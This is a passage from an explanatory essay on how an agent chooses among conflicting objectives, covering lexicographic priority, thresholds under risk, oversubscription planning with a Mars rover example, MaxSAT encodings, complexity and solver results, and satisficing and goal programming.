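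3. But there are not enough fractions. It is possible to put all fractions into a single endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain every length between 10 and 50 centimetres. The utility function therefore cannot exist.

This problem disappears if the operators measure length to the nearest millimetre and coverage to the nearest percentage point. Multiplying the length in millimetres by 61 and adding the coverage gives a utility function, since coverage can differ by at most 60 points.

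The preferences themselves are harder to defend. An agent that has them would give up 60 points of coverage for a core a hair's width longer. With exact measurements, two cores would almost never be the same length, so coverage would almost never affect the choice. Strict priority makes more sense for a target such as "a core of at least 30 centimetres", because many plans meet it and the agent can then choose among them by coverage. Preemptive goal programming applies this method to a list of targets in order of priority.

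### A list of utilities instead of one

Strict priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Suppose reaching the rim has strict priority over the core, the photograph and the relay. Reaching the rim alone is then better than completing the other three tasks, which is better than doing nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between reaching the rim and doing nothing to be exactly as good as completing the three tasks. But under strict priority, a gamble with any chance of reaching the rim is better than the three tasks and a gamble with no chance is worse, so no gamble is equally good.

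In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that an agent's preferences can still be represented numerically if it gives up continuity but keeps the other conditions. Each outcome then needs a list of utilities rather than one. To evaluate a gamble, the agent calculates the expected utility at each place in the list. It compares two gambles' lists from the left and prefers the gamble with the higher number at the first place they differ. The rover's noon plan gets (0.51, 0, 0, 0) and its dawn plan gets (0.50, 1, 1, 1), so it prefers the noon plan.

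Giving the top objective infinite weight is not equivalent to giving it strict priority. In Martin Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose from three drugs that all cure the disease. One has a 20% chance of killing the patient, another a 1% chance, and the third a negligible chance. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so the three drugs tie. With a list of utilities, the doctor should choose the safest drug.

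### When lower objectives stop counting

Hausner's lists show that strict priority is coherent under risk, but not that it is wise. Under strict priority, lower objectives count only when two plans give exactly the same chance of achieving the top one, which almost never happens. If stopping to take the photograph raises the chance of a wheel failure on the way to the rim by one in a billion, the rover must skip the photograph, even if it has plenty of energy and time.

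The satellite scheduler avoids this problem by planning as if each activity will use its estimated resources, so it ignores the small chance that a minor observation will spoil a major one. This works well enough in practice, but it means the scheduler does not apply strict priority to risks.

Huemer argues that anyone who gives a consideration strict priority has three ways to treat an action that might violate it:

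- Refuse any risk. Almost every action carries some risk, so this is absurdly demanding. A person might have made a promise and forgotten it, so someone who may never risk breaking a promise could not do anything.
- Refuse only certain violations. Almost nothing is certain, so the priority would hardly ever apply.
- Refuse risks above some threshold. This avoids both extremes but has problems of its own.

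One might instead give strict priority only to things an agent can be certain about, such as its own intentions. The doctrine of double effect forbids intentionally harming innocent people but sometimes allows harm that is only a side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may know that he does not intend to kill civilians, even if he cannot be sure that none will die. Huemer replies that people can also be unsure whether someone they intend to harm is innocent, so they must still decide how much risk to accept.

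### Thresholds and combined acts

A threshold can seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why going to a game should be fine at a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbidden at 28%. He tries to derive a threshold from *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

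In his example, a man has tickets for a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. If he did promise, keeping the promise is better than any pleasure and breaking it is worse than any inconvenience. Suppose there is a 50% chance he promised. Painting is worth at least 20 only if he promised, and the game only if he did not, so each has a 50% chance of being worth that much. Painting is more likely to be worth at least 5, and only painting can be worth more than 20, so painting dominates. If the chance that he promised falls below 50%, the game becomes more likely to be worth at least 20, and painting no longer dominates.

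This gives a threshold of 50% without picking a number arbitrarily, but it relies on ranking a kept promise above every pleasure. If keeping the promise only avoided a wrong, and painting were still worth 5, the game would always have some chance of reaching 20, while painting would have none. The threshold would then rise to 100%, and the priority would apply only to violations that are certain to occur.

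A threshold can also permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises this objection with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody can be sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose it is absolutely wrong to kill him if he is innocent, and the threshold is a 5% chance that he is. If there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent, shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden.

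The same conflict arises when the priority is to achieve something. Huemer imagines a donor who ranks the creation of a masterpiece above any amount of poverty relief. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. The donor should give the money to the poor if each grant is considered separately, but should make both grants if they are considered together, because the combined chance of a masterpiece exceeds the threshold.

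Defenders of thresholds could apply them only to whole courses of action. That may work for two skiers, but Huemer argues that it would rule out almost any criminal justice system. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is at most 1 in 10,000. After 1,054 convictions at that limit, the chance that at least one convicted person is innocent passes 10%. If each person counts only the risks they have taken themselves, a juror who has served before will need stronger evidence to convict than one who has not.

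Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to the objection in 2008 by applying the threshold to the risk that each individual faces. Two skiers at 4% each are then both below the threshold, however many others there are. Huemer objects to views of this kind by imagining a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by firing a missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million innocent people. With a 10% threshold, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, because no individual in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk.

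A similar conflict arises if the rover ignores small differences in its chance of reaching the rim. Suppose it treats a difference below one percentage point as a tie and then looks at the lower tasks. It has three plans:

- Noon: a 51.2% chance of the rim and nothing else.
- Morning: a 50.6% chance of the rim, and the photograph.
- Dawn: a 50% chance of the rim, and the core, photograph and relay.

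The rover prefers morning to noon and dawn to morning, because the chance of reaching the rim differs by only 0.6 points in each pair. But it prefers noon to dawn, because that difference is 1.2 points. Its preferences are therefore circular, like those of the stamp collector who paid for every swap.

### Ignoring very small risks

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that strict priority can still give satisfactory guidance. As Martin Smith explains, the proposal combines lists of utilities with a rule for leaving out outcomes that are too unlikely to matter. Someone driving to a pharmacy for painkillers to treat a friend's headache has a tiny chance of killing somebody. With lists alone, any chance of a death outweighs the headache, so the driver must stay at home. If the model leaves out the fatal accident, driving is better. The rover could likewise ignore the one-in-a-billion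 risk to its wheel and take the photograph.

The problem with combined acts also arises within a single act, because whether an outcome is unlikely enough to ignore depends on how finely the agent describes it. Smith imagines giving a friend a random pill from a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills, ten of them poisonous and the rest painkillers, with a threshold of 1 in 5 million. If "the friend gets a poisonous pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and the agent cannot ignore it. If each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the agent can ignore all ten. If each painkiller is a separate outcome too, every outcome falls below the threshold and the agent has nothing left to evaluate.

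Lee-Stronach therefore suggests ignoring an outcome only if it is much less likely than the most likely one. At least one outcome then always remains, but which outcomes the agent can ignore still depends on how they are grouped. If all the painkillers count as one outcome, each poisonous pill is much less likely than that outcome, so the agent can ignore it. If the painkillers count separately, every pill is equally likely, so the agent can ignore none of them.

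Smith proposes judging which outcomes to ignore by how abnormal they are rather than how improbable. A fatal crash on an ordinary drive would call for an explanation, which makes it abnormal enough for the driver to ignore. Drawing a poisonous pill from a pile known to contain some would need no explanation, since every pill was equally likely to be drawn, so that risk can't be ignored. On this view, a group of possible outcomes is exactly as abnormal as its least abnormal member, so dividing an outcome into parts doesn't make it easier to ignore.

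This also removes the conflict between separate and combined acts, but it creates another problem. If each wrongful conviction would be abnormal given the evidence, then it would also be abnormal for a million trials to produce at least one. A court could apparently ignore that outcome even though it was almost certain to happen.

### Very large finite weights

*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends strict priority using ordinary expected utility theory. One way is to give each additional lesser good less value. Suppose the rover's first photograph is worth 1, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on. The photographs' total value always stays below 2, so a rim worth 2 has priority over any number of them if both are certain. But a 1% chance of the rim is worth only 0.02, so a single certain photograph outweighs it.

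Martin Smith objects that if this method is used for headaches, it values some people's wellbeing less than others'. The objection is serious when each headache belongs to a different person. It is much weaker for photographs of the same outcrop, because the scientists probably do learn less from the hundredth than from the first.

Huemer recommends replacing strict priority with a large but finite weight. A probability *p* of violating a requirement then counts *p* times as much as a certain violation. The requirement can still outweigh everything else except in extreme circumstances.

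The operators can find such a weight by asking how much of the rover's chance of reaching the rim they would give up to be certain of completing the other three tasks. If those tasks are worth 7 in total and the operators would give up at most one percentage point, reaching the rim is worth 700. Their original weight of 8 implies that they would give up to 87.5 points, which nobody tempted by strict priority would accept. With a weight of 700, reaching the rim still outweighs the other three tasks combined when success is certain, but a one-in-a-billion risk to it no longer stops the rover from taking a photograph.

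## How is the best attainable set computed?

Once the operators have settled on weights, they can calculate the best attainable set. With so few tasks, a person could list every set and compare the totals. A rover with 40 tasks would have about a trillion sets, and a program would also have to look for a plan for each one to find out what resources it needs. Planning researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the best set without checking them all.

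### Most value within a budget, or value minus cost

*In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis, 2016) defines the two standard versions of the problem. In *oversubscription planning*, the agent wants the plan that achieves the most value within a fixed budget. In *net-benefit planning*, the agent has no budget and wants the plan with the highest value minus cost. Only net-benefit planning requires a common unit for value and cost.

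Take the weights 5, 4, 3 and 2 for A, B, C and D, and leave out the far ridge, which the battery cannot reach. Let *a* be 1 if the rover does task A and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for the others. The budget version is then to make

5*a* + 4*b* + 3*c* + 2*d*

as large as possible while 7*a* + 4*b* + 3*c* + 3*d* is at most 10. As before, {B, C, D} comes out best with 9 points, so the rover should stay and drill.

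For the net-benefit version, suppose the rover can recharge as often as it likes, but each unit of energy it uses deducts a fixed number of points from its score. Because the tasks' energy needs add up, the operators can judge each task separately. A task is worth doing if its weight is more than the points deducted for its energy. The crater rim has a weight of 5 and takes 7 units, so it is worth doing if the deduction per unit is below 5/7, or about 0.71. The limit is 1 for the core and the photograph, and about 0.67 for the data relay.

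| Price of one unit of energy | Best set | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | {A, B, C, D} | 17 |
| 0.67 to 0.71 | {A, B, C} | 14 |
| 0.71 to 1 | {B, C} | 7 |
| Above 1 | nothing | 0 |

No penalty per unit of energy makes the agent choose {B, C, D}, the best set within the budget, because any penalty low enough to make the relay worthwhile also makes the rim worthwhile. So an energy penalty can't always replace a hard limit.

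An agent's resource can also be both limited and worth saving. If the battery holds 10 units and each unit is worth 0.7 points to the operators, {B, C, D} has a net benefit of 9 − 7 = 2 and {B, C} has a net benefit of 7 − 4.9 = 2.1. The rover should then skip the relay and keep 3 units in the battery.

### When one objective changes the cost of another

The resources each objective needs rarely add up like this when the agent has to travel. Suppose a traveller has enough fuel for 100 kilometres and doesn't need to come back. A castle, worth 5 to her, is 90 kilometres north. Three villages, worth 3 each, lie along a single road south, at 80, 90 and 100 kilometres.

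A *greedy* method picks the objective that looks best, then the best one still within reach, and so on. The castle has the highest value and the highest value per kilometre, so the traveller drives north on either measure. She arrives with 10 kilometres of fuel left and a total value of 5. If she had driven south, she would have seen all three villages, for a total of 9.

The greedy method goes wrong because it counts the whole drive south separately for each village. Once she has reached the first village, each of the others adds only 10 kilometres. Recalculating the distances after every choice wouldn't help, since the first choice already takes her the wrong way.

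### Choosing the objectives first, then planning

*Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (2004) presents a method David Smith developed for NASA to choose among goals that can't all be achieved. The Hubble telescope receives many more observation requests than it can carry out, and geologists want a Mars rover to visit more rocks than its time and energy allow. Most planning systems at the time required a fixed list of goals and failed if they couldn't achieve every one. In practice, most people went through the requests greedily, much like the satellite scheduler that gave strict priority to the most important ones. Smith thought this was reasonable for a satellite that can turn quickly between targets, but not for a rover that has to drive to them.

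In his example, a rover has 8 units of energy. The first site is 4 units away, and taking a sample there takes 3 units and an image takes 1. The second site is also 4 units from the start but only 2 from the first, and an image there takes 1 unit. The rover can take the sample and the image at the first site (4 + 3 + 1 = 8), or an image at each site (4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8). Estimating each experiment separately from the start wrongly suggests that the rover can do only one, because the sample needs 7 units and each image needs 5.

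His method keeps the cost of travel apart from the cost of the experiments:

1. Estimate what each experiment would cost if the rover were already at the site. The estimate adds up the costs of the necessary actions and ignores any way in which they might interfere.
2. Draw a map of the sites, with the energy cost of each path between them. Attach each experiment to its site as an extra stop, with its scientific value as a prize and its estimated cost as the cost of getting there. The way back to the site is free.
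3. Find the route that collects the most prizes with the energy available. This is known as the *orienteering problem*, a relative of the travelling salesman problem.
4. Pass the experiments on this route to an ordinary planner, one at a time and in order, until the energy runs out.

The last step is necessary because the map leaves out some details. For example, two experiments might share a step, such as unfolding the rover's arm, or one might have to happen while the sun is on the rock.

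Location may not be the only reason that achieving one goal changes the resources needed for another. If a camera takes a lot of energy to warm up but little to keep warm, the first image takes much more energy than later ones. The map then needs two copies of every site, one with the camera cold and one with it warm. David Smith proposed finding such links automatically, by testing whether achieving one goal would greatly change the estimated resources needed for another. But each independent condition added this way multiplies the size of the map, so the method works well only if there are few of them.

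He tested a partial version, which handled only location, on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks. Its plans were typically 10% to 30% better on average than those of greedy methods, and solving the map took at most 0.3 seconds. The greedy methods did reasonably well when rocks were close together, and did as well as his method when the rover had plenty of energy. Someone whose objectives are close together and take few resources may therefore lose little by choosing greedily.

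Choosing objectives before planning is still a leading approach for large problems when a good plan is enough. In *Strategies to Improve Goal Selection in Satisficing Oversubscription Planning*, García Olaya, Riddle and Barley (2025) report that this approach often underestimates the resources needed to achieve goals, so the program selects more goals than it can achieve within its limit. Basing the estimates on real plans gave better plans at first, but the advantage shrank when the program had more time to improve its plan.

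Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, raise a more basic objection with the example of a truck that carries three packages and could deliver one to any of four towns. A program that chooses its goals by value and cost before planning may select all four towns and then search for a plan that doesn't exist. Their planner instead re-estimates, in every state it reaches, which of the remaining goals are worth pursuing. Since every goal is optional, any sequence of possible actions counts as a plan, so the planner can store the best one so far and return it whenever time runs out.

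The same example shows how hard it is to choose well by eye. The four towns, W, X, Y and Z, have deliveries worth 50, 100, 300 and 100 respectively. Benton and colleagues give the best route as X, then Y, then Z, but by their own figures, going to Z and then Y is better. Both routes use the road between Y and Z. The first route's other travel costs are 90 to reach X and 200 to go on to Y, while the second's only other cost is 120 to reach Z. The second route therefore saves 170 and gives up only the delivery to X, worth 100.

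### Making optional objectives compulsory

An ordinary planner looks for the cheapest plan that achieves every goal on a list, which seems to make it useless here. Keyder and Geffner (2009), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that it can solve net-benefit problems without any changes, if someone first rewrites the problem like this:

1. For each optional objective, add a compulsory goal that means "this objective is accounted for".
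2. Add two actions that achieve the new goal. *Collect* is free, but the agent can use it only if the objective holds. *Forgo* costs as much as the objective is worth, and the agent can use it only if the objective doesn't hold.
3. Add an action called *end*. The agent can use the original actions only before it, and the collect and forgo actions only after it. Otherwise the agent could collect an objective and then undo it.
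4. Ask an ordinary planner for the cheapest plan that achieves every compulsory goal.

Every plan for the original problem now has a counterpart that ends by collecting what it achieved and paying for what it missed. The counterpart costs

plan cost + value of the objectives missed
= plan cost + value of all objectives − value of the objectives achieved
= value of all objectives − net benefit.

The total value of all the objectives is the same for every plan, so the lowest-cost counterpart belongs to the plan with the highest net benefit. The rover's four tasks are worth 14 points in total. If it can recharge and each unit of energy used subtracts 0.7 points, some of the sets have the following figures.

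| Tasks done | Energy cost | Price of tasks forgone | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 4.9 | 7 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| {B, C, D} | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| {A, B, C} | 9.8 | 2 | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 11.9 | 0 | 11.9 | 2.1 |

The translation can also handle a budget if the rover's state includes its remaining battery charge. Using energy then adds no penalty, and the planner counts only the penalty for the tasks forgone. That is 5 for {B, C, D}, 6 for {A, C} and 7 for {A, D}, so the planner again chooses to drill. The drawback is that the planner has to treat the same situation with different charges as different states.

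The rover could account for its four tasks in 24 different orders, all with the same result, and a planner might waste time trying every one. Keyder and Geffner therefore fix the order in advance, which makes planning much faster.

They tested the translation on 180 problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. The best of the three planners designed for net benefit had found provably optimal plans for 71 of them. On the translated problems, the best ordinary planner solved 78. The improvement isn't due only to the translation, because the ordinary planner also used a better search method than the related net-benefit planner. Another planner, Mips-XXL, solved slightly fewer problems after translation (50 instead of 55).

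The result was much clearer for planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan. The ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan among those compared, or tied for it, on 97 of 110 problems, while the most successful specialized planner did so on 34. Benton and colleagues had found the opposite when comparing their planner with one that used an earlier version of the translation. Keyder and Geffner attributed this to the other planner's poor cost estimates, which led it to forgo everything, and to the earlier translation's lack of a fixed order.

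### The same problem in logic

A *clause* is a statement made of simple conditions joined by "or", any of which may be negated. In *weighted MaxSAT* (maximum satisfiability), some clauses are *hard* and must be true. The others are *soft*, and each has a weight. A program called a solver looks for a way to make every hard clause true while minimizing the total weight of the false soft clauses.

The rover's minimal conflicts supply the hard clauses, and its tasks supply the soft ones:

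- Hard: not A, or not B.
- Hard: not A, or not C, or not D.
- Soft: A (weight 5), B (weight 4), C (weight 3), D (weight 2).

Doing B, C and D makes both hard clauses true and leaves only the soft clause A false, for a penalty of 5. The penalty is 6 for {A, C} and 7 for {A, D}. Each soft clause represents an optional task, and its weight is the penalty for forgoing that task, so each total is the sum of the weights of the forgone tasks.

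Listing every conflict can be impractical, as it was for the robot that carried balls between rooms. The hard clauses can instead state what each action requires and changes at every step. The solver then chooses the objectives and finds the plan at the same time. Someone has to fix the number of steps beforehand, though, and the solver will miss any plan that needs more.

### How hard the problem is

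van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, compared three net-benefit planners, and later researchers credit them with showing that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Ordinary planning is in the same class, so in this broad sense choosing the objectives makes planning no harder than it already was.

Aghighi and Jonsson (2014), in *Oversubscription Planning*, found that this usually still holds when the actions are simpler, but there are exceptions. If no action needs any preparation but each has several effects, an agent can quickly find out whether it can achieve all its goals. It works backwards, choosing a last action that spoils none of the goals, crossing off the goals that action achieves, and repeating with the remaining goals. If it can't achieve them all, finding the largest number it can achieve is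 *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

The two versions of the problem can also differ in difficulty. Katz and Mirkis considered the simplest case, in which each objective is either met or not and none affects the cost of another. The net-benefit version is then easy because the agent can judge each objective separately. The budget version is the *knapsack problem* of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, which is NP-complete.

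This kind of hardness is often harmless in practice. A program can consider the tasks one at a time and record the best value the rover can achieve with each possible amount of energy. With only A, B and C, the rover can achieve 8 with 10 units and 7 with 7 units. When the program adds D, the rover can skip it and keep the 8, or spend 3 units on it and achieve 2 + 7 = 9. For 40 tasks and 1,000 units of energy, the program needs about 40,000 entries, far fewer than a trillion sets. The method becomes impractical only when the budget is a huge number, for example because the program has to measure energy in billionths of a unit.

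This shortcut stops working once the tasks interact more than a little. Suppose every task depends only on one shared setting, such as the position of the rover's arm. Katz and Mirkis show that a similar method still works when the arm has two positions. With three, the problem can be hard even when all the numbers are small, and the same is true for net benefit.

The budget version is not always the harder one. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) shows that when budgets are moderate, giving all goals the same value and all actions the same cost makes it easier to find the best plan within a budget, but not to find the plan with the highest net benefit.

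Tan and Grastien (2026) show in *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning* that no fast method can guarantee a set of goals close to the best one for every problem. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem in which the agent irreversibly sets each of the puzzle's variables to true or false. Each goal is a clause with three conditions, and the agent achieves it if at least one condition is true. If the agent sets each variable by tossing a coin, it misses each goal with probability 1/8, so on average it achieves 7/8 of the goals. No fast method can guarantee more than 7/8 of the largest achievable number, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which few researchers believe.

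These results all concern the worst case, so they don't predict how long a particular rover's problem will take. An agent with a deadline therefore shouldn't depend on a method that returns nothing until it has proved its answer optimal.

### How far current solvers get

On real benchmarks, a tight budget makes the search easier because fewer plans fit within it. Speck and Katz, in *Symbolic Search for Oversubscription Planning* (2021), tested 1,667 tasks at four budgets, using a planner that stores whole sets of states in decision diagrams. It found the best plan for 1,271 tasks with a quarter of the full budget and for 802 with the full budget. Across all four budgets, it solved 3,929 of the 6,668 problems, compared with 3,524 for the best method that examined states one at a time.

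*Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, July 2026) uses the same planner as a baseline for a narrower problem. The agent already has a plan that achieves all its objectives, but its budget has been cut. It may delete actions from the plan but not add or reorder any. Spacecraft operators might prefer this restriction because engineers have already checked the original commands for safety.

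Del Toro and colleagues wrote the problem as an *integer program*, which maximizes a sum of variables that can only be 0 or 1, subject to limits on other sums, like the rover's budget problem above. Their refined version tracks each condition only at the steps where an action might change it, which removed at least 83% of the limits and 86% of the variables. The table shows how many of 266 problems each method solved within 30 minutes.

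| Method | Budget 25% | Budget 50% | Budget 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner using decision diagrams | 169 | 156 | 154 |
| Integer program, first version | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Integer program, refined version | 266 | 266 | 266 |

The refined program handled plans of up to 3,537 actions, while the planner solved no problem whose plan had many more than 450. The budget does not affect how many problems the integer programs solve, because it changes only one limit.

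Deleting actions from an existing plan is an easier problem than planning from scratch, so these figures don't mean that integer programs are better at choosing objectives in general. Deleting can also give a worse result. Suppose the traveller planned to visit the castle and then drive from there to the villages, but now has fuel for only 100 kilometres. She can't delete only the trip to the castle, because the next leg of her plan starts there. The best she can do by deleting is to visit the castle and stop, for a total of 5, whereas a new plan would give her 9.

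### Letting a language model write the clauses

Few people can write their wishes as hard and soft clauses. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (May 2026), Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested whether language models can do it for them. The model reads a plain-English description and writes a short program that encodes the requirements as hard clauses and the preferences as soft ones. A MaxSAT solver then finds the best solution.

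The researchers used 300 problems of three kinds. In the first, the model had to select as many points as possible from a network without selecting two that are linked. The second involved scheduling jobs, and the third involved covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Most of the problems also included preferences. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and was optimal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

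| Method | Unlinked points | Scheduling | Covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Reason step by step in words | 4 | 1 | 36 |
| Write a program without a MaxSAT solver | 11 | 14 | 46 |
| Write clauses for the solver | 36 | 44 | 79 |
| Outline the clauses first, then write them | 56 | 59 | 87 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well with the last method, at 51%, 56% and 82%. Outlining first often made two smaller models worse. Qwen3-Coder, for example, fell from 22% to 4% on scheduling.

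The solver always finds the best solution to the clauses it receives, so the remaining errors come mostly from the translation. Preferences caused most of these errors. Gemini solved all of the points problems without preferences using the last method, but only 40% to 44% of those with preferences.

One of the paper's examples shows how easily part of a request can be missed. Six jobs have to run one at a time, some before others, and each has a preferred deadline. Without the solver, GPT-5.5 scheduled one job before another that had to precede it. With the solver, it produced a schedule that misses only one deadline, which no schedule could meet. But the instructions also required the earliest of any equally good schedules, comparing start times job by job. This schedule starts the first job at time 4, although another with the same penalty starts it at time 1.

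Orvalho and colleagues could detect wrong translations because they had written a correct set of clauses for every problem. An ordinary user has no correct clauses to compare the model's with, so a solution that is optimal for the wrong clauses can look as convincing as the right one.

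## Can an objective be lowered instead of abandoned?

In most of the examples so far, the rover has either drilled its core or left the rock alone. But a real drill can stop early, and the operators may prefer a short core to none. An objective like this can be met to different degrees, so an agent that cannot meet it in full can settle for less instead of giving it up. The agent's *aspiration level* is the degree it currently treats as good enough.

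Suppose the rover has relayed its data and has 7 units of energy left for the core and the photograph. Each unit is enough to drill 10 centimetres of core or photograph 20% of the outcrop. The operators want 50 centimetres and 80%, which would take 5 + 4 = 9 units. They could drop one task, but they could also shorten the core, photograph less of the outcrop, or do a little of both.

### Stopping at good enough

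The idea entered the theory of choice in 1955, when Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described someone selling a house. The seller considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. A year later Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*.

When options have several aspects, Simon's rule is to set a minimum for each and accept an option only if it meets all of them. Someone choosing a job can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much extra salary would make up for bad weather.

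The rule also saves a lot of searching. An agent that wants the best plan has to confirm that no other plan is better, while a satisficing agent adds its aspiration levels to its requirements and looks for any plan that meets them. Simon tried this kind of search on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100 when he looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best one.

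The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller may have to refuse $16,000 before finding out whether anyone will pay more. He also works out the best level to set each day, which is to accept any offer above the average amount the seller would get by refusing it.

For example, suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000. On the third day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day, the seller should therefore reject anything below $15,000 and accept only $16,000 or $18,000. That rule brings in $16,000 on average, so on the first day the seller should reject anything below $16,000. The best aspiration level falls as the deadline gets closer.

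This calculation requires the probability of every offer, which few sellers know. Simon expects them to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. In *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe a study of online used-car sales in which virtually all the dealers did this, starting high and cutting the price at fixed intervals until the car sold. They conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the options and their probabilities, but can do very well when the agent doesn't know them or when nobody could compute the best option. Some of the favourable evidence, including the study of car dealers, comes from their own work.

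An agent that finds no satisfactory option can lower its aspiration level or search for more options, and Simon expects persistent agents to rely more on searching. But he doesn't say which level to lower first when an agent has several, and the rover's operators need to know that.

### Measuring how far a plan falls short

*Goal programming* answers by measuring how far each plan misses its targets. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson first used it in 1955, to work out executive pay. If the rover drills *c* centimetres and covers *v* percent of the outcrop, the operators' two targets become

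*c* + *n*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> = 50

*v* + *n*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub> = 80.

Each *n* is the amount by which the plan falls below a target, and each *p* is the amount by which it goes above. Neither can be negative, and for each target at least one of them is zero. The program minimizes the unwanted deviations. The operators want to avoid only shortfalls, but if the core had to fill a 50-centimetre tube exactly, they would want to avoid an excess as well.

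The *weighted* version multiplies each unwanted deviation by a weight and adds up the results. Centimetres can't be added to percentages, so the operators first divide each shortfall by its target. A unit of energy then reduces the core shortfall by 10/50 = 20% of its target or the coverage shortfall by 20/80 = 25% of its target. With equal weights, the rover therefore takes photographs until it reaches 80% coverage and drills with the remaining energy.

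The *preemptive* version gives one target strict priority. It minimizes the shortfall on that target, then uses the next target to choose among the plans that achieve that minimum. A third version minimizes the largest shortfall.

| Version | Core | Coverage | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, equal weights | 30 cm | 80% | 40% and 0% |
| Weighted, core counts double | 50 cm | 40% | 0% and 50% |
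| Preemptive, core first | 50 cm | 40% | 0% and 50% |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 39 cm | 62% | 22% and 22% |

The weighted version goes to extremes in this example because each centimetre of core counts the same, however long the core already is. The rover switches from one extreme to the other once the core's weight exceeds 1.25 times that of coverage. Operators who want a compromise need the last version, or a formula that penalises large shortfalls more than proportionally.

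Lowering a target can also backfire. Suppose the operators keep equal weights but decide that a 35-centimetre core is enough. A unit of energy now meets 10/35, or about 29%, of the core target, but only 25% of the coverage target. The rover therefore drills first and ends with a 35-centimetre core and 70% coverage. The core is longer than it would have been under the original, higher target. As with swing weights, the operators should reconsider the weights whenever they change a target.

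Targets that are too easy can leave resources unused. If the operators ask for only 30 centimetres and 60%, the rover can reach both with 6 units. The formula gives it no reason to use the seventh, even if the operators would welcome a longer core. They can fix this by having the program look for further improvements once it has met every target.

### Lowering one level at a time

All three versions need some way to compare a missing centimetre with a missing percentage point, unless strict priority makes the comparison unnecessary. The economists Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten proposed another way to avoid the comparison, called *aspiration adaptation theory*, which they published in German in 1962 and Selten presented in English in 1998. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) explains the theory using a firm that cares about profit and market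 share and cannot trade one against the other.

The agent needs three things:

- A grid of aspiration levels. For each objective, the agent lists a few levels that it might aim for, and a point on the grid combines one level for each objective.
- An urgency order, which says which objective to raise first, which to try next, and so on.
- A retreat variable, which is the objective to lower when the agent cannot reach its current levels.

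The agent doesn't know in advance which points on the grid are feasible, but it can test them one at a time. Suppose the rover's operators consider core lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 centimetres and coverage of 0%, 40% and 80%. Raising the core is more urgent, and coverage is the retreat variable. Yesterday the rover had 8 units of energy for the two tasks and achieved 40 centimetres and 80%. Today it has 7, and the operators start from yesterday's levels:

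1. They test 40 centimetres and 80%. This takes 8 units, so it isn't feasible.
2. They lower the retreat variable by one step. A core of 40 centimetres with 40% coverage takes 6 units, so it is feasible.
3. They try to raise the more urgent objective. A core of 50 centimetres with 40% coverage takes 7 units, so they adopt these levels.
4. The core is now at the top of its scale, so they try to raise coverage. A core of 50 centimetres with 80% coverage takes 9 units, which is too much. Neither level can rise, so they stop and carry out the plan.

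The operators only had to decide which level to lower and which to raise, and they tested four of the 15 points. They never had to say how many centimetres of core a percentage point of coverage is worth.

The procedure never stops at a plan if another feasible plan is higher on one objective and no lower on the other. Any plan that reaches certain levels also reaches all lower ones, so if such a plan existed, the operators could still raise one objective by a step without lowering the other. This holds only for the levels on the grid, so a coarse grid can miss small improvements.

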